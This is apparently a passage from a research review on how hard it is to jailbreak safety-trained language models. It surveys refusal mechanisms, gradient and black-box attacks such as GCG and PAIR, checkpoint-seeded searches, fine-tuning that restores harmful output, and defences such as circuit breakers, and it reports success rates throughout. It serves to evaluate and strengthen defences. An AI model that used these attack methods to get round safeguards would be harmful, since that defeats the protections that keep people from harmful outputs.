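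Yet adding any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect on how often a model refused, and the choice of direction mainly changed the style of the refusal. Removing the safety direction made refusals of harmful requests collapse, but the models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of requests that were unclear or beyond their abilities. Refusal has several parts, but the part that blocks harmful requests is still easy to switch off, so the correction makes little practical difference for undesired outputs.

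Recognising harm also appears to be separate from refusing. *Minionese* (2026) summarises earlier evidence that models represent the two along different directions, and that a model may still represent a request as harmful after a jailbreak has suppressed the refusal. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that this recognition grows stronger as a harmful reply gets longer, but can be read clearly only at certain tokens, such as those that mark the start of the assistant's turn.

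### The weights behind harmful replies

Refusal is only half of the story, because a model that has stopped refusing must still write the reply. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked for the weights that this depends on. They collected harmful replies from chat models whose refusals they had disabled, then scored every weight w by

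score = w × (gradient of the loss with respect to w)

The loss here is low when the model assigns the harmful reply a high probability. A strongly negative score means that setting the weight to zero should make that reply less likely. For example, a weight of 0.5 with a gradient of −0.2 scores 0.5 × −0.2 = −0.1, so setting it to zero should raise the loss by about 0.1. The researchers set the weights with the most negative scores to zero, except those that also mattered for ordinary tasks.

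The researchers removed only about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights, or about 40,000 to 80,000 in an 8-billion-weight model. Harmfulness scores fell sharply in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and two larger Qwen models under every jailbreak they tested that did not retrain the model on harmful examples. Removing random weights of similar size did not have this effect. General abilities mostly survived, though the models followed instructions less well and refused more harmless requests. When the researchers also disabled refusal, the models often responded to harmful requests with incoherent text.

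Different types of harm share much of this mechanism. Weights chosen only for their role in writing malware also mattered for hate speech and instructions for physical harm. The whole mechanism is intact in the unaltered models, and a prompt that gets past the refusal can activate it.

Safety training leaves the mechanism behind harmful replies in place but makes it easier to separate from the model's other abilities. In chat models, the researchers could reduce harmful replies with little damage to other abilities, while in the corresponding base models the two were more entangled. They traced the change through successive versions of OLMo-3-7B, an open model with published checkpoints. After supervised fine-tuning, the separation still depended mostly on refusal and disappeared when they disabled refusal. From the direct preference optimisation stage onwards, they could impair harmful writing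 itself.

Safety training seems to concentrate part of the mechanism that produces harmful replies in fewer weights. This contradicts the simplest version of the view that safety training is shallow, in which it only adds a refusal at the start of the reply and leaves the underlying mechanism unchanged. The concentration might help a developer who wants to remove those weights, but it gives no protection while they remain. Orgad and colleagues acknowledge that their comparisons can't fully separate the effect of safety training from that of additional training.

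With the weights removed, the models could still recognise harmful requests and explain the danger. Fine-tuning on 30 harmful examples largely restored their ability to write harmful replies, although some of the new replies had the right form but no usable content.

### Suppressed knowledge and missing knowledge

A successful search can recover a fact that a model has learned but safety training suppresses, but it can't recover a fact the model never learned. However, the same search can make a model write a sentence the searcher has already chosen, whether or not the model learned the fact.

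Geiping and colleagues forced Llama-2 to write a chosen 15-digit number, so a searcher could probably find a prompt that makes a model write any given six-digit number. But if a safe's six-digit combination appears nowhere in the model's training data, finding a prompt for each of the million possible combinations would not reveal which one opens the safe.

When a search forces only an agreeable opening, the model writes the rest of the response itself. That text may be correct if safety training only suppressed the relevant knowledge, but it will probably be fluent guesswork if the model lacks that knowledge. An evaluator can check whether the content is correct to tell the two cases apart.

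Fine-tuning can also test whether safety training removes an ability or only suppresses it, because relearning a suppressed ability should take much less training than learning a new one. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, and its rate of harmful replies rose from 1.5% to 87.9% after six gradient steps. Six steps are far too few to teach a model the content of so many different answers.

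In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. The filtered models knew much less about the subject but did as well on unrelated tests. They also resisted relearning it through up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant text. The models and measures differ too much for an exact comparison with the six steps on Llama-2, but the contrast is what one would expect if filtering prevents learning and safety training mostly suppresses what a model has learned.

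However, filtering can't stop a searcher from supplying the missing facts. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt.

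## How much more search does a more strongly aligned model require?

More safety training makes undesired replies harder to find up to a point, as expected if the training mostly suppresses them. In the study that comes closest to measuring this directly, a gradient search needed more than eight times as much computation on a fully trained model as on the base version to get harmful replies to half of its requests. But an intermediate version of that model was harder to search than the final one, and extra safety training made a different model easier to search. The answer depends heavily on what "more strongly aligned" means, which researchers measure in several ways.

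### Measures of alignment strength

The simplest measure of alignment strength is the training stage, since developers train a model in several stages and researchers can compare the versions in order. Checkpoints, copies of the weights saved partway through training, allow finer comparisons within one stage. For adversarial training, in which developers train a model on attacks, researchers can count the attacks or the computation used. These measures all describe what developers did to the model, and are valid only if more training means stronger alignment.

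Other measures are based on the model's behaviour. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) uses decision scenarios with two options, one more consistent with alignment training, and records how often a model recommends that option under a neutral prompt. A Llama base model recommended it 49% of the time on average across 20 scenarios, so it had no overall leaning. The study then applied three interventions to each scenario in which a model favoured the aligned option. They reversed the recommendation in 25.0% of cases for a GPT model and 1.7% for Claude. In 59 of Claude's 60 cases, none of 50 sampled replies chose the other option. Fifty samples can't rule out a probability of up to about 6% that Claude would choose it in any one case, but the results fit the expectation that a stronger default takes a stronger intervention to reverse.

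The refusal margin can be read directly from the model's logits. Li and Liu (2025), in *Logit-Gap Steering*, take the highest logit among a list of tokens that begin refusals and subtract the highest among tokens that begin agreement, both at the first position of the reply:

Δ = ℓ_refusal − ℓ_agree

Softmax turns differences between logits into ratios between probabilities, so at a temperature of 1 the leading refusal token is e^Δ times as likely as the leading agreement token. Li and Liu compared base and aligned versions of three small models on the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench:

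| Model | Median margin, base | Median margin, aligned | Odds of refusal over agreement, aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | −3.8 | 1.5 | 4.5 to 1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.8 | 12.7 | 330,000 to 1 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.4 | 14.8 | 2.7 million to 1 |

In every family, the margin was wider in the aligned version for at least 97.5% of the requests. Measuring at the first token is reasonable because between 92% and 99% of the aligned models' replies began with a token from the refusal list.

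The margin is much less useful for comparing different model families. Li and Liu warn that its scale depends on the tokenizer and the token lists, and they rank Qwen and Llama in opposite orders in two passages of their paper. The margin also predicts relative difficulty poorly. The margins of the small Qwen and Llama models differ by 11 units, yet one crude baseline attack succeeded on 70.8% of requests for Qwen and 67.5% for Llama. Within a single model, however, inputs that narrowed the margin more tended to succeed more often, even when the method that produced them was not designed to narrow it.

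### Behavior Expectation Bounds

In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) offer a theory, called Behavior Expectation Bounds, that links the strength of a model's alignment to the length of prompt needed to undo the alignment. They score every sentence between −1 and +1 for some behaviour, such as politeness, and define a model's alignment as the average score of the sentences it produces.

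The theory treats the model's distribution over text as a mixture of two components, one well behaved and one badly behaved:

P(s) = α P₋(s) + (1 − α) P₊(s)

For example, P₋ could be the distribution of rude text and P₊ the distribution of polite text. α is the weight of the rude component before any prompt, so stronger alignment means a smaller α.

A prompt changes the weights by Bayes' rule, in the way that evidence changes the odds between two hypotheses. After a prompt s, the odds of the rude component over the polite one are

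α/(1 − α) × P₋(s)/P₊(s)

If the prompt is much more typical of rude text than of polite text, the second factor is large and the model continues mostly as the rude component would. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The starting log-odds are log(α/(1 − α)), and each sentence of the prompt adds some evidence, measured in nats. One nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

Suppose each sentence in the prompt adds 1 nat to the log-odds of the rude component, which starts with a weight of 10⁻³, or log-odds of −6.9. Raising its weight to 99%, or log-odds of 4.6, takes 11.5 nats, so the prompt needs 12 sentences. With a starting weight of 10⁻⁶, it takes 18.4 nats, or 19 sentences. Making the rude component a thousand times rarer therefore adds only seven sentences.

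The main theorem states this in general form. Suppose the badly behaved component has an average score of at most γ, a negative number, after any prompt. Suppose also that text drawn from it supplies on average at least β nats of evidence per sentence. Then there is a prompt of

(log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4) / β

sentences after which the model's next sentence has an average score below γ + ε. The required length grows with the logarithm of 1/α, so as long as α is above zero, some prompt of finite length is enough.

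Wolf and colleagues extend the result to some common safeguards. If a developer puts a fixed instruction to behave well before every conversation, the prompt length that the theorem guarantees is sufficient grows in proportion to the instruction's length. In a conversation, the model's own polite replies count as evidence for the polite component, so the user must add more text to outweigh them. If the developer samples n replies and shows only the best one, the guaranteed length grows by log(n)/β. If β is 1 nat per sentence, choosing the best of 100 replies adds about five sentences.

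### Why sharper separation could make prompting easier

The length also depends on β, which measures how easy the two components are to tell apart. If rude and polite text are very different, each rude sentence is strong evidence and fewer are needed. Here are the lengths from the example above, with two values of β:

| Starting weight of the undesired component | 1 nat per sentence | 5 nats per sentence |
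|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 12 sentences | 3 sentences |
| 10⁻⁶ | 19 sentences | 4 sentences |

Safety training might change both the weight and the evidence per sentence. If it cut the weight from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁶ but raised the evidence from 1 nat per sentence to 5, the required prompt would shrink from 12 sentences to 4. The model would misbehave less in ordinary use but be easier to prompt into misbehaving. At 5 nats per sentence, training would have to lower the weight to about 10⁻²³ to keep the requirement at 12 sentences.

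Wolf and colleagues found some evidence of such an effect in Llama 2 models with 13 billion parameters. They couldn't extract the badly behaved component from a model, so they approximated it with a copy fine-tuned to show the bad side of a behaviour. For both behaviours they tested, agreeableness and attitudes to immigration, the estimated evidence per sentence was about five times as high for the chat model as for the base model. They conjecture that safety training makes undesired behaviour more accessible. Leaving this as a conjecture seems right, since they tested only two behaviours and approximated the component.

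In the same experiments, log(1/α) for the Llama models was between 18 and 30, which corresponds to weights between about 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹³, and each sentence supplied 5 to 20 nats. When Wolf and colleagues fed the chat model text sampled from the disagreeable copy, the theory predicted a turning point after about three sentences, close to what they observed. An instruction to behave well delayed the turning point by about one sentence.

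### Does the theory describe safety-trained models?

Writing the distribution as a mixture assumes very little, since any distribution can be split into two parts. Requiring α to stay fixed regardless of text length is a stronger assumption. Both terms are nonnegative, so P(s) is at least α P₋(s). Safety training can therefore make a rude text less likely by a factor of at most 1/α, however long the text is.

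Suppose training instead made every rude sentence a thousand times less likely, regardless of what came before it. Ten rude sentences would then be 10³⁰ times less likely, and twenty would be 10⁶⁰ times less likely. No fixed α above zero fits such a model, so the theorem no longer guarantees that a suitable prompt exists. The theory therefore suits models whose resistance mostly disappears once an undesired text has begun. Qi and colleagues found something close to this in Llama-2-7B-Chat, where training had mainly changed the first few tokens of the reply. Training a model to recover partway through a harmful answer makes the theory's assumptions fit it less well.

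The other conditions can also fail. The badly behaved component must stay bad after every prompt, and it must remain distinguishable from the good one however long the prompt gets. Wolf and colleagues show that if the evidence per sentence shrinks as the prompt grows, the required prompt length can depend on α in other ways. Their guarantee also covers only the next sentence, while a harmful answer may take several paragraphs. Their experiments concern attitudes and opinions, so they don't show whether a few sentences could make a model comply with requests for dangerous instructions that it normally refuses.

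Search effort also depends on more than prompt length. Someone who has a good stand-in for the undesired component, like the fine-tuned copy in the experiments, can sample a prompt from it with hardly any search, but anyone else has to find the sentences. Suppose each sentence of the prompt has ten candidates, only one of which is right. If every correct choice visibly improves the result, the searcher can settle one sentence at a time, which takes at most 120 trials for a 12-sentence prompt and 190 for a 19-sentence one. If only the complete prompt has a visible effect, the searcher may need 10¹² trials for the shorter prompt and 10¹⁹ for the longer one. The same reduction in α could therefore raise the search effort by about 60% or by a factor of ten million, depending on how much feedback the searcher gets. Which figure is closer to the truth has to be measured, because it can't be derived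 from the theory.

### Computation needed at each training stage

In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) measured attack effort in FLOPs. Processing L tokens with a model of N parameters takes about 2NL operations, and computing gradients adds about twice as many. They added up the FLOPs used by the target model, any helper model, and the judge that reads each reply. Their main measure is the average number of FLOPs used per request by the time an attack has succeeded on half of the 200 requests taken from HarmBench.

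They compared four versions of Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters: the base model, the version after supervised fine-tuning, the version after direct preference optimisation, and the final version. The last training stage used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which trains a model on tasks whose answers a program can check. They attacked each version with GCG and with two black-box methods, PAIR and JailBroken. PAIR uses another language model to rewrite the request after each failure, and JailBroken tries a set of fixed rewordings. The table gives the compute needed to reach 50% success, in trillions of FLOPs, with the success rate after ten steps in brackets.

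| Version of Tulu 3 | GCG | PAIR | JailBroken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 59 (100%) | 11 (100%) | 9 (100%) |
| After supervised fine-tuning | Not reached (31%) | Not reached (42%) | 52 (50%) |
| After preference optimisation | 521 (52%) | 80 (75%) | 41 (67%) |
| Final | 504 (54%) | 72 (79%) | 26 (90%) |

All four versions are the same size, so the ratios between them are roughly ratios of steps. GCG needed eight to nine times as many steps on the last two versions as on the base model. JailBroken needed only about three times as many attempts on the final version, so the same training protected far less against the attack that takes less compute.

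For all three attacks, search effort was highest after supervised fine-tuning and then fell. Ehghaghi and colleagues found the same pattern on JailbreakBench, another set of harmful requests, although it shares some requests with the first set. They suggest that preference training covers too few attacks and that rewards for correct answers can weaken refusals. The developers of Tulu 3 had also reported that safety declined over these stages.

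These results don't rule out that search effort rises with alignment strength, because training stage may be a poor measure of that strength. The later stages of Tulu 3 aimed largely at making the model more useful, and training on checkable answers has little to do with refusing. A later version has had more training, but it isn't necessarily trained more strongly against undesired outputs.

A second comparison in the study is harder to explain that way. Qwen3-4B-SafeRL is a version of Qwen3-4B with extra reinforcement learning for safety. Against PAIR, the extra training raised the compute needed to reach a 50% success rate from 31 to 45 trillion FLOPs and lowered success after ten steps from 98% to 75%. Against JailBroken, the compute needed rose slightly, from 21 to 25 trillion FLOPs. But GCG's success rate rose from 36% on the ordinary version to 67% on the safety-trained one, where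 it reached 50% at 189 trillion FLOPs.

Ehghaghi and colleagues point out that the extra training used attacks written in natural language, while GCG finds strings unlike any of them. That explains why the training might not help against GCG, but not why it made the model more vulnerable. GCG searches for a string that makes the model begin its reply with one fixed opening. The extra training may have made that opening easier to reach or more likely to lead to a harmful reply, but the experiment doesn't test this. The paper's summary statement that safety training made attacks take more effort is true only of the two black-box attacks, not the white-box one.

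The searches were short, which limits what these comparisons can show. GCG ran for at most ten steps of 128 candidates each, or 1,280 candidates, compared with about 256,000 in a standard run. "Not reached" means only that the search hadn't reached 50% by that early point. The absolute FLOP counts reported may also be too low. By the paper's formula and average text lengths, one call to the judge should take about 32 trillion FLOPs, more than the total reported for JailBroken on the base model. The ratios between models are probably more reliable.

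### Model size and adversarial training

Ehghaghi and colleagues also compared three sizes of Qwen2.5 with the same kind of alignment training. The compute needed to reach 50% rose twentyfold for GCG between the 0.5-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion one, from 20 to 400 trillion FLOPs, but less than threefold for JailBroken, from 8 to 23 trillion. They conclude that larger size protects well against searches that need a lot of compute and poorly against those that need little.

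Part of this contrast comes from measuring effort in FLOPs. GCG runs the target model more than a hundred times per step, so it uses more compute on a larger model even if the search takes no more steps. JailBroken runs the target only once per attempt, and most of its compute goes to the judge, which uses the same amount for every target. Using the paper's formula and average text lengths, I estimate that a GCG step takes about five times as much compute on the larger model, so the rest of the increase comes from roughly four times as many steps. For JailBroken, the number of attempts rose about two and a half times. The increases for the two attacks are therefore much closer in steps or attempts than in FLOPs.

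Some attacks that take little compute work less well on larger models. One of the fixed baselines that Li and Liu tested, with a single attempt per request, succeeded on 68.9% of AdvBench requests with the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, 23.5% with the 7-billion model, and 5.2% with the 72-billion model. JailBroken could try several rewordings, and its success rate after ten attempts fell only from 99% with the 0.5-billion model to 94% with the 7-billion model.

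Ehghaghi and colleagues connect their results with an earlier paper, *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025). In Ehghaghi and colleagues' summary, larger models are not consistently more robust, but giving the attacker more computation improves attack success substantially and predictably. If that holds generally, a developer can't rely on size alone for robustness, because an attacker can compensate by searching longer.

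Adversarial training may work better on larger models. In a small experiment, Li and Liu fine-tuned two models to resist four of their attack texts, then tested four others left out of the training. On a 0.5-billion-parameter model, the unseen texts still succeeded 63.8% of the time, and attack texts found by a new search succeeded 56.2% of the time. On a 7-billion-parameter model, the unseen texts succeeded 1.5% of the time and a new search failed completely, while refusals of harmless requests rose only to 1.7%. The larger model seems to have generalized from the four training texts, while the smaller one mostly did not. Li and Liu tried only one training set-up and one type of search, so a stronger search might still succeed on the larger model.

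### Searches that start from earlier checkpoints

Comparing checkpoints of the same model avoids most of the problems with comparing model families, because the architecture, size and tokenizer stay the same. Wang, Anshumaan and colleagues (2025) attacked versions of the same models, ranging from weakly to fully aligned, in *Functional Homotopy*. The versions closest to the fully aligned model were consistently the hardest to attack, so in this comparison search effort rose with alignment strength.

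Search progress on a weaker version of a model also carried over to a stronger one. On Llama-2 7B, a random search starting from scratch succeeded on 37.5% of 200 requests after 1,000 iterations, while one that built on progress from weaker versions succeeded on 99.5%. On Llama-3 8B, the success rate rose from 47.0% to 76.5%. On Mistral and Vicuna, which are less strongly aligned, both approaches succeeded almost every time within 500 iterations, leaving little room for improvement.

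Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Under Pressure*, report an even larger difference for training against prompt injection. They tested two defences of this kind, StruQ and SecAlign, on two models, with ten examples for each combination. These are the percentages of examples on which the search forced the chosen word:

| Defence and model | GCG from scratch, 500 steps | GCG from scratch, larger budget | With progress from earlier checkpoints |
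|---|---|---|---|
| StruQ, Llama-3-8B | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| StruQ, Mistral-7B | 60 | 60 | 100 |
| SecAlign, Llama-3-8B | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| SecAlign, Mistral-7B | 30 | 30 | 100 |

The larger budget made no difference. It matched the total number of steps the checkpoint search used, which averaged about 5,000 for Llama-3-8B with SecAlign. However, Yang and colleagues stopped any search whose loss had not improved for 250 steps, so some of the searches from scratch may have ended long before using their full budget. The comparison shows that these searches got stuck, but it is less clear that they would have failed with 5,000 productive steps.

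The result for refusal training is similar but weaker. Yang and colleagues further trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on data that included 2,000 safety examples, then tried ten harmful requests. Searching the final model from scratch succeeded on two requests, while a search that built on earlier checkpoints succeeded on six. They counted any reply without a standard refusal phrase as a success.

The sentence-by-sentence example above helps explain these results. On a weakly aligned version, small improvements to an input have a visible effect, so the search can make progress. As training continues, an input that worked on one checkpoint usually needs only a few changes to work on the next. A search that starts on the final model gets little or no feedback from its early attempts, even though a working input exists. In these cases, stronger alignment mainly removed the feedback that guides the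 search.

A search that uses checkpoints still needs many steps in total, and few attackers have access to a commercial model's intermediate versions. But a developer who judges how well protected the final model is by the number of steps a search from scratch needs can greatly overestimate its protection.

### Why the results don't fit one curve

The data from Wang and colleagues don't fit a simple model of search effort in which every request has the same chance of success in each step, with a lower chance on more strongly aligned models. That single number per model therefore doesn't predict success at every budget. GCG succeeded on 44.5% of requests to Llama-3 within 500 iterations. If the remaining requests had had the same chance in the next 500, the total would have reached 69%, but it reached only 59%. For Llama-2, the simple model predicts 78% after 1,000 iterations, but the actual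 figure was 63.5%.

Evidently, either some requests are much harder than others or some searches get stuck, and either would make later steps less productive. Black-box attacks on recent commercial models show the same slowdown. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), about half of one iterative attack's successes against Fable 5 came at the first step.

Which model is harder to attack can also depend on the search method. After 1,000 iterations, AutoDAN, a search that evolves readable prompts, had succeeded on 61.5% of requests with Llama-2 and only 19.5% with Llama-3. But random token search succeeded more often on Llama-3, at 47.0% compared with 37.5% on Llama-2. No single scale of alignment strength can therefore rank the two models correctly for both searches.

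Even with one attack, which model is easier to break can depend on how much compute the attacker uses. Ehghaghi and colleagues found that with little compute, PAIR succeeded more often on the safety-trained Qwen3-4B than on the ordinary version, but with more compute it succeeded more often on the ordinary version. Effort also varies with the type of request. On the safety-trained version, JailBroken needed about five times as much compute to reach 50% success on harassment, the best-protected category, as on cybercrime. The extra training had increased the compute needed to attack harassment requests, but attacks on cybercrime requests gained more success per FLOP than before.

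Wang and colleagues prove that finding an input that produces a chosen output is NP-hard if nothing is assumed about the model, because even a two-layer network can encode a class of logic puzzles that no known algorithm solves efficiently. The theorem concerns the worst case over all networks, so it doesn't imply that aligned models are hard to search or that further alignment makes them harder. How fast search effort grows depends on the model and on how well the search exploits its structure.

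## When a search fails, is the output unreachable or was the search too weak?

A successful search shows that an output is reachable, because it ends with an input that anyone can check. A failed search means either that no permitted input produces the output or that one does and the search missed it. If a search obtains harmful replies to 30 of 100 requests, at least 30 are reachable (assuming the judge made no mistakes), but a better search might reach any number of the other 70. When researchers have retried a reported failure with a better search, they have usually found working inputs.

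### When gradients mislead the search

The first clear lessons came from image classifiers. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine published defences against small image changes that cause misclassification. The designers claimed the defences worked even against attackers with white-box access. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning that inputs that fooled the classifier still existed but the gradients no longer led to them. Attacks adapted to each defence completely defeated six of these seven and partly defeated the other.

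A defence might round every number in the input to the nearest whole number before passing it to the classifier. At 2.1 the gradient is zero, because a tiny change still rounds to 2. But 2.6 rounds to 3, which might change the answer. Randomness can also mislead a search, since a gradient from one run may not apply to the next. In very deep computations, gradients can shrink to almost nothing or grow too large to use.

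Athalye and colleagues list five signs that a search is failing for reasons like these:

- One step of search works better than many.
- Black-box attacks work better than white-box ones.
- Attacks that may change the input without limit still fail on some cases.
- Random guessing finds inputs that gradient search misses.
- Allowing larger changes to the input doesn't raise the success rate.

A defence can show none of these signs and still depend on obfuscated gradients, as Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*.

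A search with good gradients can still fail because its objective is poor, for example when it targets the opening "Sure, here is" in a model that has learned never to start a response that way.

### Tests with a known solution

One way to tell a weak search from a resistant model is to test the search on a problem that is known to have a solution. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues did this for image classifiers in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022). They kept the defended network but replaced its last layer with one that separates slightly altered copies of an image from copies altered by the full amount allowed. Every fully altered copy then counts as a successful attack. If an attack finds none, its failures against the original defence are little evidence that the defence works. For 11 of 13 published defences, the original evaluation failed this test.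 Other researchers had already broken nine of those 11, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two.

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, applied the idea to language models. They first tried to make the chat model Vicuna produce one to three tokens of toxic text, using two existing search methods, ARCA and GBDA. With 30 adjustable tokens, ARCA succeeded 6% or 8% of the time, depending on their position in the conversation, and GBDA succeeded at most 1% of the time. Either safety training had removed nearly all the inputs that would work, or the searches were too weak to find them.

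To find out, they built harmless test cases for GPT-2:

1. They took short pieces of text from Wikipedia. GPT-2 continues some of these in almost the same way whatever comes before them. After "Barack", for example, it nearly always writes "Obama".
2. They put every possible sequence of a given length in front of the text and recorded what GPT-2 wrote next. Where there were too many sequences, they tried a million at random. (GPT-2 has about 2.5 billion two-token sequences.)
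3. They chose a rare output as the target, one that about one sequence in a million produces. With "The first name [" in front of "Barack", for instance, GPT-2 would probably write a closing bracket.
4. They gave the search the fixed text and the target, and checked whether it found any sequence that worked, whether or not it was the one they already knew.

There are eight sets of cases, with between 2 and 20 adjustable tokens. Brute force solves every case by construction. The table gives the percentage of cases each search solved, first with the original number of adjustable tokens and then with more.

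| Adjustable tokens | ARCA | GBDA |
|---|---|---|
| Original number | 11.1 | 3.1 |
| Twice as many | 14.6 | 6.2 |
| Five times as many | 25.8 | 8.8 |
| Ten times as many | 30.6 | 9.5 |

Even with ten times the room, the better search missed more than two-thirds of the solutions. Random guessing would have been competitive. If one sequence in a million works, a million independent random draws will include at least one that works about 63% of the time.

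These rates affect how strongly a failed search suggests that no working input exists. Suppose a researcher thinks it equally likely that a working input exists and that none does. If the search finds a working input only 11% of the time when one exists, its failure lowers the probability that one exists from 50% to 47%. With a 95% success rate, failure would lower it to about 5%. A report of a failed search should therefore include the search's success rate on similar problems with known solutions. Mishra and colleagues had such a check when they failed to match steered activations with text, because the same algorithm had recovered every prompt from normal activations.

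Passing the test is necessary but not sufficient to show that a search is strong enough. Brute force can only build test cases whose solutions are fairly common, and the inputs that produce a forbidden sentence may be far rarer than one in a million. Carlini and colleagues also used GPT-2, which they consider easier to attack than an aligned model. A search that fails on GPT-2 is unlikely to do better on a chat model, and even a search that succeeds on GPT-2 may fail on a chat model.

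"Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?" conjectured that a better search would get harmful text out of aligned models. The GCG search appeared the following month and made Vicuna-7B write 88% of a set of harmful sentences word for word. The two studies used different targets, but the gap in their success rates is so large that Vicuna's apparent resistance must have come mostly from weak searches.

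Carlini and colleagues had also found a hint of this in models that accept images. An image is made of numbers that can change smoothly, and the model turns it into vectors much like soft inputs. They searched over images for at most 500 steps and obtained the chosen toxic text every time from all four systems they tested, one of which had been trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback.

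### Training against the search itself

Developers can run a search during training and teach the model to resist what it finds. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, did this with GCG, in a method called R2D2. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B for 500 updates while keeping a pool of 180 attack strings. Before each update, GCG improved eight of the strings by five steps against the current version of the model. The update then reduced two losses, along with a third that preserved general ability:

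L_away = −log(1 − p(target | x))

L_toward = −log p(refusal | x)

Here x is an attack string from the pool, the target is the text GCG is meant to force, and the refusal is a fixed sentence. The first loss makes the target less likely, and the second makes the refusal more likely.

GCG succeeded on 5.9% of requests to the resulting model, Zephyr R2D2, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat. GCG's loss on R2D2 stayed high even after many steps. On a set of 200 requests from HarmBench, both GCG and the older AutoPrompt scored 0% against R2D2. Later in 2024, *Efficient LLM Jailbreak via Adaptive Dense-to-sparse Constrained Optimization* (Hu, Yu and colleagues) reported 26.5% on the same model and requests with a different optimiser, using at most about two-thirds of GCG's computation. Inputs that produced the undesired output therefore existed for at least a quarter of the requests, and GCG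 had failed to find them.

Black-box methods had already succeeded on many of these requests, with PAIR reaching 57.5% and TAP, a related method, 76.5%. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so the best white-box rate must be at least 76.5%. Mazeika and colleagues noticed that R2D2 helped less against attacks unlike GCG. The training had targeted GCG's strings and objective, whereas PAIR and TAP write readable requests and don't need the reply to begin with a particular phrase.

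The newer optimiser also does better than GCG when the target is an exact sentence. With 20 adjustable tokens, GCG made Llama-2-7B-Chat write 41.3% of AdvBench's 574 harmful sentences word for word, while the newer optimiser's best version managed 75.4% with the same number. At least 34% of the sentences therefore had a working 20-token prompt that GCG missed, so some of the earlier failures on Llama-2 came from the search and not from the limit on prompt length.

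Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, explain why this kind of training leaves gaps. A robust model has to resist worst-case changes to each training prompt, and those prompts have to cover the ways people naturally write. Earlier methods concentrated on the first requirement, so a model might refuse an optimised string and still comply when someone puts the same request in the past tense.

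To address this, they generate many varied prompts for each harmful answer and train against disturbances to all of them. They report considerably better robustness than earlier methods. They also prove that the average loss on generated prompts differs from the average on natural ones by at most 2Mε, where M is the largest possible loss and ε measures how far the generated prompts depart from natural ones. But nobody knows ε for real language, and an average over natural prompts gives almost no weight to a rare string that produces the harmful answer.

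### Circuit breakers and soft inputs

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, tried to avoid training against particular attacks altogether. (Andy Zou also led the GCG study.) Their method changes the activations that accompany harmful text, whatever prompt led to it. If a is an activation in the original model and a′ the corresponding activation in the new one, training on harmful text reduces

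max(0, cos(a, a′))

The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, so the loss pushes the new activations away from the directions that used to produce harmful replies. A second loss keeps activations on ordinary text close to their original values.

The reported attack success rates fell sharply. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, GCG's rate fell from 44.5% to 2.5%, and the average over nine attacks and plain requests fell from 38.1% to 3.8%. Even for a search over soft inputs, the rate fell from 80.4% to 9.6% on Llama and from 92.1% to 15.7% on a Mistral model.

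The soft-input figures should have raised suspicion. Kuratov and colleagues later showed that one free vector can make a similar Llama model reproduce more than a thousand tokens, so a searcher with many free vectors ought to succeed nearly every time. Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, made the same point from experience with image models, where unrestricted attacks should reach 100%. They then repeated the evaluation with small changes and no tuning:

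| Soft-input search | Mistral with circuit breakers | Llama-3 with circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|
| Original evaluation | 15.7% | 9.6% |
| Different optimiser and starting point | 57.2% | 51.7% |
| The same, checking 20 replies per request | 100% | 100% |

The first change required no extra computation, yet it accounts for roughly half of the final rate. The second also changed what counts as success, since one harmful reply out of 20 was now enough, which gave the judge 20 chances to make a mistake on each request. Schwinn and Geisler checked 20 of the successful replies by hand and found one error, but other replies to that request were harmful. The 100% figure may be slightly too high, but the claim of robustness to soft inputs was clearly wrong.

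Like steering, soft inputs can put a model into states that no text produces, so this re-evaluation doesn't show how many text prompts work. Other evidence suggests that many do. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of threats to generative AI, cites a study by Bullwinkel and colleagues in which attacks spread over several turns succeeded about 54% of the time on models with circuit breakers. It also cites a study by Nasr and colleagues in which attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of 12 recent defences.

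### Training the gradients

Gabrielli, Sestito and Masi (2025), in *Inverse Language Modeling towards Robust and Grounded LLMs*, train a model with inversion in mind. Besides predicting the next token, the model must allow its input to be read back from its gradients. The training loss is

L = L_forward + 2 L_backward

The first term is the usual error in predicting the next token. For the second, the researchers calculate the gradient of that error with respect to each input embedding and pass it through the model's output layer as if it were an activation. They penalise the model when the result doesn't identify the input token. They hoped that a model with meaningful gradients would be less likely to accept gibberish in place of a real prompt.

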